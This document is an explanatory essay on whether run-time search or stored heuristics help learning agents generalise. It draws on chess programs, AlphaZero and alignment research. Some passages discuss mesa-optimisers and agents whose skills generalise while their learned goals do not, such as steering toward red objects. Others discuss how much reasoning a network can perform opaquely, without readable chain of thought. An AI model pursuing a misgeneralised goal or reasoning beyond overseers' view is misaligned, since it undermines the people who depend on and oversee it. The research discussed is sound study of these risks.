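# Run-time search versus stored heuristics: which lets a learning agent generalise across tasks?

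## What run-time search and stored heuristics are

An artificial agent, such as a chess program or a robot controller, has two broad ways of deciding what to do. It can use run-time search, which means that after training, while the agent is in use, it generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and chooses among them. Or it can apply a stored heuristic, a rule that its programmers or its training fixed before the task arrived. Most strong systems combine the two, and researchers disagree about which does more to help an agent cope with many different tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared it.

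### The basic terms

A policy is a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, however the agent computes it. A lookup table implements a policy, and so does a program that calculates for an hour before every move. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) called the same idea a "strategy" and gave two deliberately bad examples: playing the first legal move on a numbered list and playing a legal move at random.

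A value function estimates how good a situation is, without naming an action. Shannon's approximate value function for chess compares the two sides' pieces, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. A few games have an exact value function. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. An agent with an exact value function needs to look only one move ahead, but nobody has found a simple one for chess.

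A heuristic is ordinarily a rule of thumb, and early AI researchers used the word mainly for hints that guide a search. "Stored heuristic" is a broader term for any rule or learned mapping that is fixed before the task arrives and gives an action or an estimate without search. Examples include Shannon's piece count and a neural network that outputs a move directly.

Planning is search over sequences of actions. It needs a world model, which represents how the environment changes when the agent acts. In chess, the rules of the game are a complete world model. An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail irrelevant to the task, such as a map of a maze that shows junctions and corridors but not individual cells. Amortisation means using compute during training so that a network can later give answers directly instead of searching for them.

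### One maze, two programs

For example, an agent might have to get from one cell to another in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where it can step to any neighbouring cell unless a wall is in the way. The purely stored solution is a table that gives the best next step for every pair of start and goal cells. The table has 100 times 99 entries, or about 10,000, and the agent needs one lookup per step.

Breadth-first search stores nothing about the maze in advance. The program marks the start cell, then every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and records which neighbour led to each cell. When it marks the goal, it follows these records backwards to recover a shortest path. It never marks a cell twice, so each query marks at most 100 cells.

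For 1,000 mazes, the table grows to about 10 million entries, while the search program doesn't change. A 10-by-10 grid has 180 places where an inner wall can stand, so there are 2^180 possible layouts (roughly 10^54, though many seal off some cells), which is too many for any table to cover.

The table is still the better choice when an agent makes many trips through the same maze. Filling it for one maze takes 100 breadth-first searches, one outward from each goal, or about 10,000 cell visits. On these worst-case figures, the agent must make roughly 100 trips through the maze before the table saves as many visits as filling it took. An agent that meets each maze only once never saves that many.

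The maze also makes search look easier than it is in larger problems, because it has only 100 cells. For chess, Shannon considered calculating every line of play to the end of the game, and estimated that there would be 10^120 variations. He also considered a "dictionary" holding the correct move for every position, which he estimated would need about 10^43 entries. He rejected both as impractical.

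Practical programs therefore work somewhere in between. In the maze, "step in whichever open direction brings you nearer the goal" is a very short stored heuristic. It works in many mazes but gets stuck at the first dead end that leads toward the goal. The same idea becomes useful inside a search. The A* algorithm first examines the cells with the lowest total of steps already taken plus the straight-line count of steps remaining. It usually reaches the goal after examining fewer cells than breadth-first search, and it still finds a shortest path because the straight-line count never overstates the true distance.

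A trained neural network also differs from a table, because training compresses many cases into a fixed set of numbers, the network's weights. The network may or may not give correct answers for mazes outside the training set.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go and chess have far too many continuations for a program to examine them all in order of distance. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows a partial tree of positions and puts most of its effort into moves that have done well so far. For each move in the tree the program keeps a count of visits and an average result. It then repeats a cycle of four steps, usually hundreds or thousands of times:

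1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree, taking at each position the move with the highest score, until it comes to a move that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the new position is. Early versions did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting who won, hence the casino in the name.
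4. Backing up values: it carries the estimate back along the path to the current position, adds one to each visit count and updates each average, always from the viewpoint of the player whose move it is.

When the time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The score in the selection step has to balance moves that look good against moves that the program has hardly tried. A standard formula is Q + c·√(ln N / n), where Q is the move's average result, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that, in 100 visits to a position, the program has tried move A 60 times with an average of 0.55, move B 30 times with an average of 0.50, and move C 10 times with an average of 0.45. With c set to 1, the scores are 0.83, 0.89 and 1.13. The program tries C next, although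 C has the lowest average, because ten tries are weak evidence.

A learned heuristic changes this calculation. Suppose a trained policy network assigns each move a probability P of being the best: 70% for A, 28% for B and 2% for C. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, and its successors use a score close to Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n). The same three moves now score 0.66, 0.59 and 0.47, so the search returns to A and will rarely visit C. This saves a lot of computation if C is a weak move, but if C is the winning move, the search may run out of time before establishing that.

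A second network can estimate the value of a position directly, so the search doesn't have to play the game out. The policy network makes the search tree narrower, and this value network makes it shallower. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo as combinations of learned policy and value functions with search and self-play. Search also shapes the policy network. During training, AlphaZero plays against itself, and its policy network learns to predict how often the tree search chose each move. This process, called amortisation, turns what the search found in earlier games into a stored heuristic for later ones. It is therefore hard to credit AlphaZero's playing strength to search or the learned networks alone.

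Shannon had already seen the need for a mixture. He called a program that examines every line to a fixed depth "type A", and calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at an optimistic millionth of a second per evaluation. His "type B" program would use a second function to choose which moves to explore. For comparison, he cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions when choosing a move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put type A ahead, and most programs today are closer to type A with some of type B's selectivity.

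### Given models, built models and memory

People often use "thinking" at run time to describe quite different processes. AlphaZero searches with a model that its programmers supplied, the rules of the game, so it never has to learn how a knight moves.

An agent that does not know a game's rules must build a model of the game before it can search. Luo and colleagues describe a system called Twin that writes a program as a hypothesis about how the game works, checks it against what it has already observed, and then searches inside it. Some of Twin's actions are worth taking only because they reveal a rule. Unlike AlphaZero, such an agent can search flawlessly and still fail because its model of the game is wrong.

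REGENT, another system in the survey, adapts to a new game by retrieving moments that resemble the current situation from demonstrations of that game. It combines the actions recorded there with a policy trained beforehand, without changing the weights, building a model or comparing plans. This adaptation through memory depends on similar-looking situations requiring similar actions, which may no longer hold if the rules or objective change.

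In the maze, these three cases correspond to having the floor plan, feeling along the walls to draw one, and following the footprints of someone who got through. An experiment that shows a benefit from following footprints is not evidence about search. An agent can also have a world model without searching at run time. Dreamer 4, for example, uses its world model in training, where it trains a policy inside a learned simulation of its environment.

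### New instances and new tasks

A claim that an agent generalises means little unless we know what was new to the agent. The new task might be a different start and goal in a familiar maze, or a different maze with the same rules. A maze whose doors open only one way would be a harder change, and a sliding-block puzzle harder still. Breadth-first search can handle all of these if someone specifies the legal moves and the goal. One-way doors may be a serious obstacle for an agent that has to learn these itself.

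In their survey, Luo and colleagues sort tests of game-playing agents by what researchers kept out of training. Some tests hold out levels. The Procgen benchmark, for example, generates fresh levels in 16 game-like environments, which exposes agents that memorised their training levels. Other tests hold out a mode of a game, which may change the objective, opponents or rules. Experiments with Atari games found that even this fairly small change can make a policy fail. The most ambitious tests hold out whole games. Google DeepMind's SIMA agent acted in games absent from its behavioural training, but its vision components had trained on images from some of them, and Luo and colleagues count only Goat Simulator 3 as fully held out.

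Luo and colleagues point out that these categories are not a scale of difficulty. A new mode can overturn a game's rules, and two different games may share controls and goals.

The word "generalist" is similarly ambiguous. DreamerV3 uses one training method with unchanged settings on more than 150 tasks, but learns a separate model and policy for each. Gato, another DeepMind system, uses a single set of weights for Atari games, language and robotics. DreamerV3's results show that the same method works across many tasks, but not whether anything learned on one task helps with the next.

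### Where the question came from

Shannon chose chess partly because he hoped a solution would help with other problems, such as translation, logical deduction and circuit design. The first program designed with generality as its aim was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. As Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) describe in *In Pursuit of Mind*, it worked by means-ends analysis. It found the most important difference between the present state and the goal, then chose the action that best reduced that difference. If the action was not yet possible, it treated the obstacle as a new problem. For example, if a traveller in Pittsburgh wants to be in California, over 2,000 miles away, the program selects a flight. The traveller has no ticket and is not at the airport, so the program works on those problems next. A later version first solved the whole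 problem in abstract form, then filled in the details.

The program kept its general method separate from its knowledge of specific tasks. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) lists a core of 4,700 words of computer memory that made no reference to any particular task. A separate part for symbolic logic took 2,100 words, and one for the Missionaries and Cannibals river-crossing puzzle took 900. A person had to write the task-specific parts. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among the program's weaknesses, since knowing which actions and which features of a situation to consider is a large part of solving any problem. Newell's later work on if-then rules also contributed to expert systems, which relied on hand-coded knowledge of one field.

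The question came up again in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training would produce a network that itself runs a search. By then, programmers no longer entirely controlled whether a system used search or heuristics.

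Researchers currently hold roughly three views. Some expect a general learner that searches at run time to generalise best, because it can fit its answer to the task at hand. Others expect most of the generalisation to come from heuristics that a large network stores during broad training, with search adding comparatively little. A third group would rely on specialised agents and hand-coded knowledge, and cover many tasks by combining systems that each do one job well.

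## The case for a general learner that searches at run time

The most developed theoretical argument that run-time search generalises best comes from alignment researchers, who meant it partly as a warning. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call the training process the "base optimiser", since it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and they call a trained system that is itself an optimiser a "mesa-optimiser".

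On this definition, something can get good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. The definition is easy to apply to a chess program but much harder to apply to a neural network. The forum post *Searching for Search* cautions that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn, and that search could take many more forms than the usual examples suggest.

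### Splitting a fixed training budget

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They hypothesise that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training, from search at run time, or from both.

Their model has an environment with N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a system that can contribute x bits of search at run time costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the system's behaviour directly, and training has to divide them among the N instances. Each instance therefore gets

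(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this as large as possible. An extra bit of search helps in all N instances, while an extra bit of tuning helps in only one. So it pays to keep adding search until the next bit of it would cost N bits of training.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. To see how the model behaves, suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², so that each further bit of search costs more than the last:

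| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search makes almost no difference with 10 instances but provides all the optimisation with 1,000. The agent still gets much less optimisation per instance with 1,000 than with 10, but with search this amount stops falling beyond 200 instances, whereas without search it keeps shrinking towards zero.

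Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants mostly follow policies that evolution tuned directly, and these policies have to be simple because they must work in a wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimising themselves, using what they perceive at the time, and humans do enough of it to cope with entirely new environments.

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. If a fifth of all tuning were useful on every instance, training without any search would give each of the 1,000 instances 2,008 bits, about 20 times what search gave them in the table, and the best x would drop from 100 to about 2.5. A commenter on the forum where the argument appeared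 raised a similar worry, noting that the language model GPT-2 did well across many tasks with a single prediction policy. The commenter took this to suggest that the returns to shared training rise as the number of tasks grows.

Another commenter objected to the assumption that f(x) doesn't depend on N. They argued that a good searcher needs some built-in knowledge of its surroundings, or it will waste run time redoing work already done in training, and that more varied surroundings presumably require more of this knowledge. Someone on the authors' side replied that f(x) will vary somewhat, but that environments differ mainly in how much search they need and less in how hard it is to build a searcher. Nobody in the exchange had measurements to settle this.

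### When one search procedure is shorter than many rules

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can compress a complicated policy. As with the maze tables earlier, the search procedure can take less space to store than the policy it replaces, but here it also needs a description of each new task.

Suppose each of N tasks needs its own stored heuristic of h bits, which makes N·h bits altogether. One search procedure takes S bits, plus m bits per task to describe the rules and the goal, or S + N·m. The search version is shorter once

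N > S / (h − m).

If the search procedure takes 50,000 bits, each heuristic 2,000 bits and each task description 500 bits, the formula gives 33.3, so the search version is shorter from 34 tasks upwards. At 34 tasks, the heuristics take 68,000 bits and the search version takes 67,000. At 1,000 tasks, the heuristics take 2 million bits and the search version takes 550,000.

These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If describing a task takes as many bits as solving it, search never becomes shorter. If 1,400 of the 2,000 bits are the same in every heuristic, the agent can store those once, and the threshold rises from 34 tasks to 487. If the agent can read the rules and the goal off its surroundings at run time, it doesn't need to store any descriptions, and the threshold falls to 26.

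Even for a single task, a search program can be shorter than a stored solution if the solution is long. Breadth-first search fits into a program of perhaps 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. Writing out a route through one maze takes 2 bits per step, so the search program is shorter than any route of more than 2,000 steps. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar example to suggest that if training favours short programs, it might find one that solves all mazes even when the training data contains only one maze.

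A short program helps an agent only if training finds it. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost any training process to have some bias towards simplicity, and cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even when nobody penalises complexity. But they also list reasons why search might not appear. Training improves a network through small changes, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no improvement. A penalty on running time would favour answers computed in advance. And some tasks, such as classifying random noise, have no structure to compress.

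### Making heuristics when the task arrives

John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* that humans mostly don't plan by generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, and that we shouldn't expect capable trained systems to do so either. Many people picture search this way, but it quickly becomes infeasible as plans get longer. If a plan has 20 steps with four options at each, there are about 1.1 trillion plans to consider.

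His example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen stores to choose from will look for a free hour first, since time is the tight constraint, and then pick a store close to where they'll be, without ever comparing complete plans. Splitting a problem up this way can greatly reduce the search. If the 20-step plan breaks into four stretches of five steps, each with a known subgoal, only 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 candidates remain.

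Wentworth adds that an agent can generate heuristics at run time by relaxing the problem. It drops one of the constraints, solves the easier version and uses the result as a guide to the original. The straight-line count that guides A* through a maze is one such heuristic. Without the walls, the length of the shortest route is the number of steps across plus the number of steps up or down. Removing walls can shorten the best route but never lengthen it, so the count never overstates the true distance.

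Now suppose the exit opens only with a key. The exit is 6 steps east of the agent and the key is 10 steps west. If the agent ignores both the walls and the key, it estimates 6 steps and heads east. If it ignores only the walls, it estimates 26 steps, 10 to the key and 16 back to the exit, and heads west. The agent needs no stored rule about keys, but it does have to ignore the right constraint. Leon Lang made this point in a comment on Wentworth's post, arguing that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction unless the agent already has a sensible way of breaking problems into parts.

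Wentworth observes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is useful for planning most road trips, wherever they start and end. So an agent could generate a heuristic once and reuse it for new goals, along with stored solutions to common subproblems. Even a good searcher would gradually accumulate heuristics and solutions this way, but unlike an agent that only has stored ones, it could produce more when those weren't enough.

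Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network's weights) doesn't select for inner search. He replied that relaxation made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks, though he still rejected the claim that training favours compact programs. Thane Ruthenis argued, without relying on compactness, that agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they could not have memorised, and that if failure is fatal, selection directly favours general problem-solving.

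### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, came to a related position by asking how to measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what its makers built in), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases the formal definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. If two systems with similar priors reach the same skill level at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

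Chollet wants to exclude skill that a program gains only because its developers gave it more data. A program could store millions of game situations, each with a good action, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough data it could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve, because its measure of similarity stays fixed. Chollet thought in 2019 that deep learning systems worked in much the same way. That judgement has become harder to maintain since later systems scored highly on his own benchmark.

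Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require search. He separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces for particular tasks. One of his examples of an intelligent system is an engine that looks at a puzzle and writes a program to solve it, which would ordinarily involve search. Another is the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game, with the trained network as the skill program. A learner that picked up new heuristics from very few examples would score well without comparing any plans. The definition also doesn't count how much computation a system uses, so it doesn't penalise an agent for thinking about each puzzle for a week instead of answering immediately.

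Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, endorses the idea but expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical problem that the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which Chollet uses to test his definition, may measure aptitude for a particular class of abstract puzzle.

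### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods have been general ones that use more and more computation. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and eventually a method that relies on computation overtakes their programs. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computing.

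A chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Much the same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in human knowledge. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

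In the essay, Sutton credits both search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale indefinitely, although people sometimes cite it as support for search. Only his chess and Go examples involve run-time search, and he says that learning a value function through self-play was also important in Go. His speech and vision examples are about learning from data, and they fit a large network full of stored heuristics at least as well as they fit a searching agent. He argues against relying on knowledge that humans put in by hand.

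Sutton and Chollet disagree about whether to build basic assumptions about the world into a learning agent. Sutton says researchers should stop building in ideas such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex and agents should discover that complexity for themselves. Chollet wants general systems to start with assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry, since he thinks these allow humans to learn so efficiently. They also draw different lessons from the 1997 chess match. Sutton sees it as a victory for a general method, while Chollet points out that neither the program nor what its builders learned carried over to anything except similar board games. Both can be right about the match, because a general method can produce a system that works only on a very narrow range of tasks.

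### What has to be true for search to generalise

A learner can generalise across tasks only if they share some structure. By the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet concludes that intelligence always has a limited scope, and he counts humans as specialists. People are good at finding a short tour through a small set of points on a map, apparently because they can use perception. But when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. A search program would only need its objective reversed to switch between the two tasks. So humans, the usual example of general problem-solvers, seem to rely heavily on stored heuristics for finding tours.

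But search can work across tasks that share only their rules, while heuristics also need the solutions to have something in common. A commenter on the forum version of the 2019 argument illustrated this with a game. The player starts with a random string of characters and adds A or B to it on each of ten turns. After every turn, a hash function scrambles the string. The player wins if the final string, in binary, begins with a 1. The solutions to different rounds seem to share no pattern that a heuristic could exploit, so a player without search should win about half the time. A program that tries out complete sequences of ten letters needs only two attempts on average to find a winning one. Another commenter, who believed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, agreed that this claim should cover only "realistic" tasks and admitted to having no definition of those.

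The agent also needs a usable model. In the hash game it can compute exactly what each move will do. The same defender of heuristics pointed out that search generalises well only when an agent can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how valuable those are. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules. Developers did not use AlphaZero's approach for the video games Dota and StarCraft, and on this commenter's reading most of the optimisation there happened during training. Small errors in a learned model add up quickly. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a whole 20-step plan right only 36% of the time. Search can make this worse because it picks the plan with the highest estimated value, which may be the highest only because the model overestimates it.

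An agent can have a perfect model of its environment and still pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent's ability to search may generalise while its goal does not, so that it plans an excellent route to a red object.

Finally, the agent needs enough computing power for the search. Sutton relies on computing becoming cheaper, but even large improvements add little depth to an exhaustive search. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in the 20 years between his chess and Go examples. On Shannon's figures, looking one more move ahead for each side in chess also multiplies the work by about a thousand, so 20 years of progress would add only one move per side.

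Exploiting the structure of a problem can save far more. For example, finding the longest path through an arbitrary network is extremely hard, but it is easy if the links run in one direction and never form a loop. An agent has to notice this structure to benefit from it, so it must either have stored that knowledge in advance or spend some of its run time working it out.

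## The case for heuristics stored in a trained network

Researchers who favour stored heuristics expect a large network, trained on enough varied data, to handle most new tasks by combining responses it has already learned. They therefore see search as unnecessary, or as a refinement that developers can add late. For example, an agent that has learned to follow corridors, back out of dead ends and fetch keys before trying doors can get through many unfamiliar mazes without comparing routes.

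An agent with 1,000 stored routines can form a billion different chains of three. It doesn't need to search through them if it also has rules for choosing each next routine based on what it observes. People disagree about how often such rules still lead to good choices when the task is new.

### Plenty of parameters but few steps

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) disputes the idea that training favours search because search programs are short. People write short programs, he argues, because their own time is more valuable than the computer's. If computing power were unlimited, the shortest program for a problem would usually be some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably about as short as a sorting program can be, but sorting ten items takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

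Gradient descent works under different limits. Vendrov imagines a network that can run at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The goal of training is to find the parameters that give the best approximate answers within those limits. Parameters are plentiful, so a compact algorithm has little advantage, and any computation used for search can't be used to run a better policy.

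If an agent has 30 options at each step, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position, looking four steps ahead gives 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions. Evaluating each of them with a network takes 810,000 forward passes (runs through the network from input to output) per decision, compared with one pass for a network that outputs a move directly. The search also wouldn't fit inside one pass of Vendrov's imaginary network, which has only 50 steps. Examining the positions one after another would take at least 810,000 steps, and examining them all at once would leave less than one bit of memory for each.

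*Searching for Search* describes another difficulty, which is specific to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each layer has its own weights and cannot pass information back to itself. If a search needs to evaluate positions at ten successive stages, the network has to learn the evaluation function ten times, so search loses much of its apparent advantage in compactness.

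One commenter on Vendrov's post defended another form of the compression argument. Training starts from random weights, and simple behaviours may correspond to more settings of the weights than complicated ones do, so training would tend to find simple behaviours anyway. Vendrov answered with the example of a model consisting of a single N-by-N table of numbers. Almost no such table has a description shorter than itself, so he expected the pressure towards short descriptions to be tiny. They didn't resolve the disagreement.

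Vendrov allows that training might still produce something like a thermostat, which pursues a target by comparing the current temperature with the desired one, without evaluating alternatives. It might also produce search in randomised mazes, where a heuristic has few shortcuts to exploit. He thinks evolution is a poor guide to what training will do, because a genome, unlike a modern network, has to be compact.

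### How strict the step limit is

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the elementary operations that a network has to perform one after another. Any number of parallel multiplications counts as one step. Adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps, because a program can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662 steps for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They also point to a result in complexity theory that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit with few sequential steps can solve planning problems in general. They therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle with much planning in one pass. The result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't exclude short searches.

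Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers and a width of d numbers, reading S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 50 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 50 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,100 steps. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights but adds only 200 steps, or about 5%. So widening a network adds a lot of room for stored heuristics but very little for sequential search. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly added sequential computation by having models write out more reasoning before they answer.

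### Cheaper searches and longer computations

Several commenters objected that Vendrov had pictured search as exhaustive. One expected networks to learn many heuristics about what usually works and a much more efficient search that uses them. If a stored heuristic keeps only the best three of the 30 options at each of four steps, 3⁴ = 81 sequences remain out of 810,000. In a two-player game, a program that always examines the best move first can skip enough branches to reach the same decision as a full search after examining only about 1,800 of the 810,000 positions.

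Vendrov agreed that networks might already do something like this, but he wouldn't call it very search-like, because search contributes so little of the result. Picking one sequence out of 810,000 takes 19.6 bits of optimisation. In the version with three options per step, the heuristic supplies 13.3 of those bits and search supplies the other 6.3.

Part of this dispute is about words. Another commenter used "search" for any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan, however few candidates it compares, while Vendrov kept the word for methods that evaluate many. They also differed over something more substantial. A critic argued that a bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine without a long process of evolutionary trial and error, whereas humans managed it without generations of breeding better engineers. Vendrov put human success down mainly to language and imitation,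 which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. His explanation seems incomplete, because culture can pass on an invention only once somebody has come up with it.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

The step limit applies to a single pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning makes 1,000 passes, and each can read what the earlier ones wrote. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 passes allow a chain of up to 11.7 million steps, although only the written tokens carry conclusions from the end of one pass to the start of the next. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, does poorly on sudoku and a similar number puzzle called KenKen when it has to answer without written reasoning. A step limit would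 predict this, but results from two kinds of puzzle are weak evidence.

Recurrent designs lift the depth limit without requiring the network to write out intermediate steps. A looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops and lets the network reuse one evaluation function. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a draft repeatedly before finishing it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the model can take up to 28.6 times as many steps between readable outputs as the matching Gemma 4 model, if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable. The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrence of this kind, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Sheffield and colleagues quote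 OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so any looping probably adds only modest depth.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of getting good answers. For each task x, a direct optimiser searches for the answer y that minimises a loss L(x, y), where a lower loss means a better answer. Monte Carlo tree search is his standard example. An amortised optimiser is trained on a collection of tasks with known solutions. Training finds the weights φ that make a function f(x; φ) match those solutions as closely as possible on average, and for a new task the agent just computes f(x; φ).

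A commenter gave an example from language models. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network that scores answers. The developer can have the language model generate many answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or the developer can train the language model on those scores until its first answer is usually good, which is amortised optimisation.

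The two methods differ most outside the training distribution, the range of cases that the training data represent. To find a square root, a direct method guesses a number, squares it, and raises or lowers the guess until the result fits, which works as well for 400 as for 40. An amortised method might store a simple curve, such as the parabola that gives the right answers for 1, 25 and 100. Between 1 and 100, the curve is never off by much more than 1, but for 400 it gives about −84 instead of 20.

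Millidge predicts that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. A chess program with tree search, for example, needs only the rules and a great deal of computation. An amortised agent should stay close to its training data and gain steadily less from extra training, as other networks do. If someone asks a model trained on internet text from 2022 for a textbook from 2100, the output that best matches its data is what people in 2022 would have guessed the textbook to contain.

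These predictions depend on how developers get the data. One commenter pointed out that an agent can use extra computation to gather more experience, and with enough exploration its data would include the unusual solutions that a direct optimiser finds. Another thought that Millidge had mistaken the weaknesses of current networks for weaknesses of amortisation itself, since a network trained this way could develop a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge accepts that this could happen, but expects the fixed length of a forward pass to make it difficult.

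Amortisation can also reduce performance on familiar tasks. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues note that policy networks which map a situation straight to an action can give suboptimal estimates of the best policy. Direct optimisation also has problems, and Millidge's list includes large numbers of possible actions, randomness and hidden information. He expects advanced AI to combine the two methods but rely mostly on amortisation, much like people, who act on habit in familiar situations and plan when a task is new and important enough.

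### Switching between heuristics

*Malign generalization without internal search*, an Alignment Forum post, describes an agent that repeatedly classifies its situation and runs the routine stored for that class, without comparing possible actions. In the post's example, a lunar lander sets its left thruster to 45% and its right to 50% if the landing pad is to the left. It swaps these values if the pad is to the right, and sets both to 35% if the pad is directly below.

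In training, every landing pad was red, so the agent learned to steer towards red ground. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it flies competently to the crater. The post uses this to show that the failure in the earlier red-door example can also happen without search.

The post then considers a scaled-up agent whose stored routines could be very complicated, such as proving a theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris, and argues that there is no fundamental barrier to high competence in the real world. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route surely involves search. The post allows for searches within routines and claims only that no single search has to govern the whole agent. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it means the example can't show that heuristics alone are enough for broad competence.

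Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 argument the post was answering, replied that such an agent is still an optimiser, with a switch that selects its objective. He expected robust capabilities to require optimisation, though he said he was pretty uncertain. The post's author thought Hubinger's reply stretched the word "objective" too far, since one could also describe a calculator as maximising the probability of whatever its code makes it display.

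### When the training data give no guide

The most serious problem with stored heuristics is that they work only for the cases they cover. The lander can tell a pad from a crater only by colour, and the parabola contains no information about numbers above 100. Combining routines doesn't help if the task needs one that the agent lacks, or if the agent chooses between them using a cue that no longer works.

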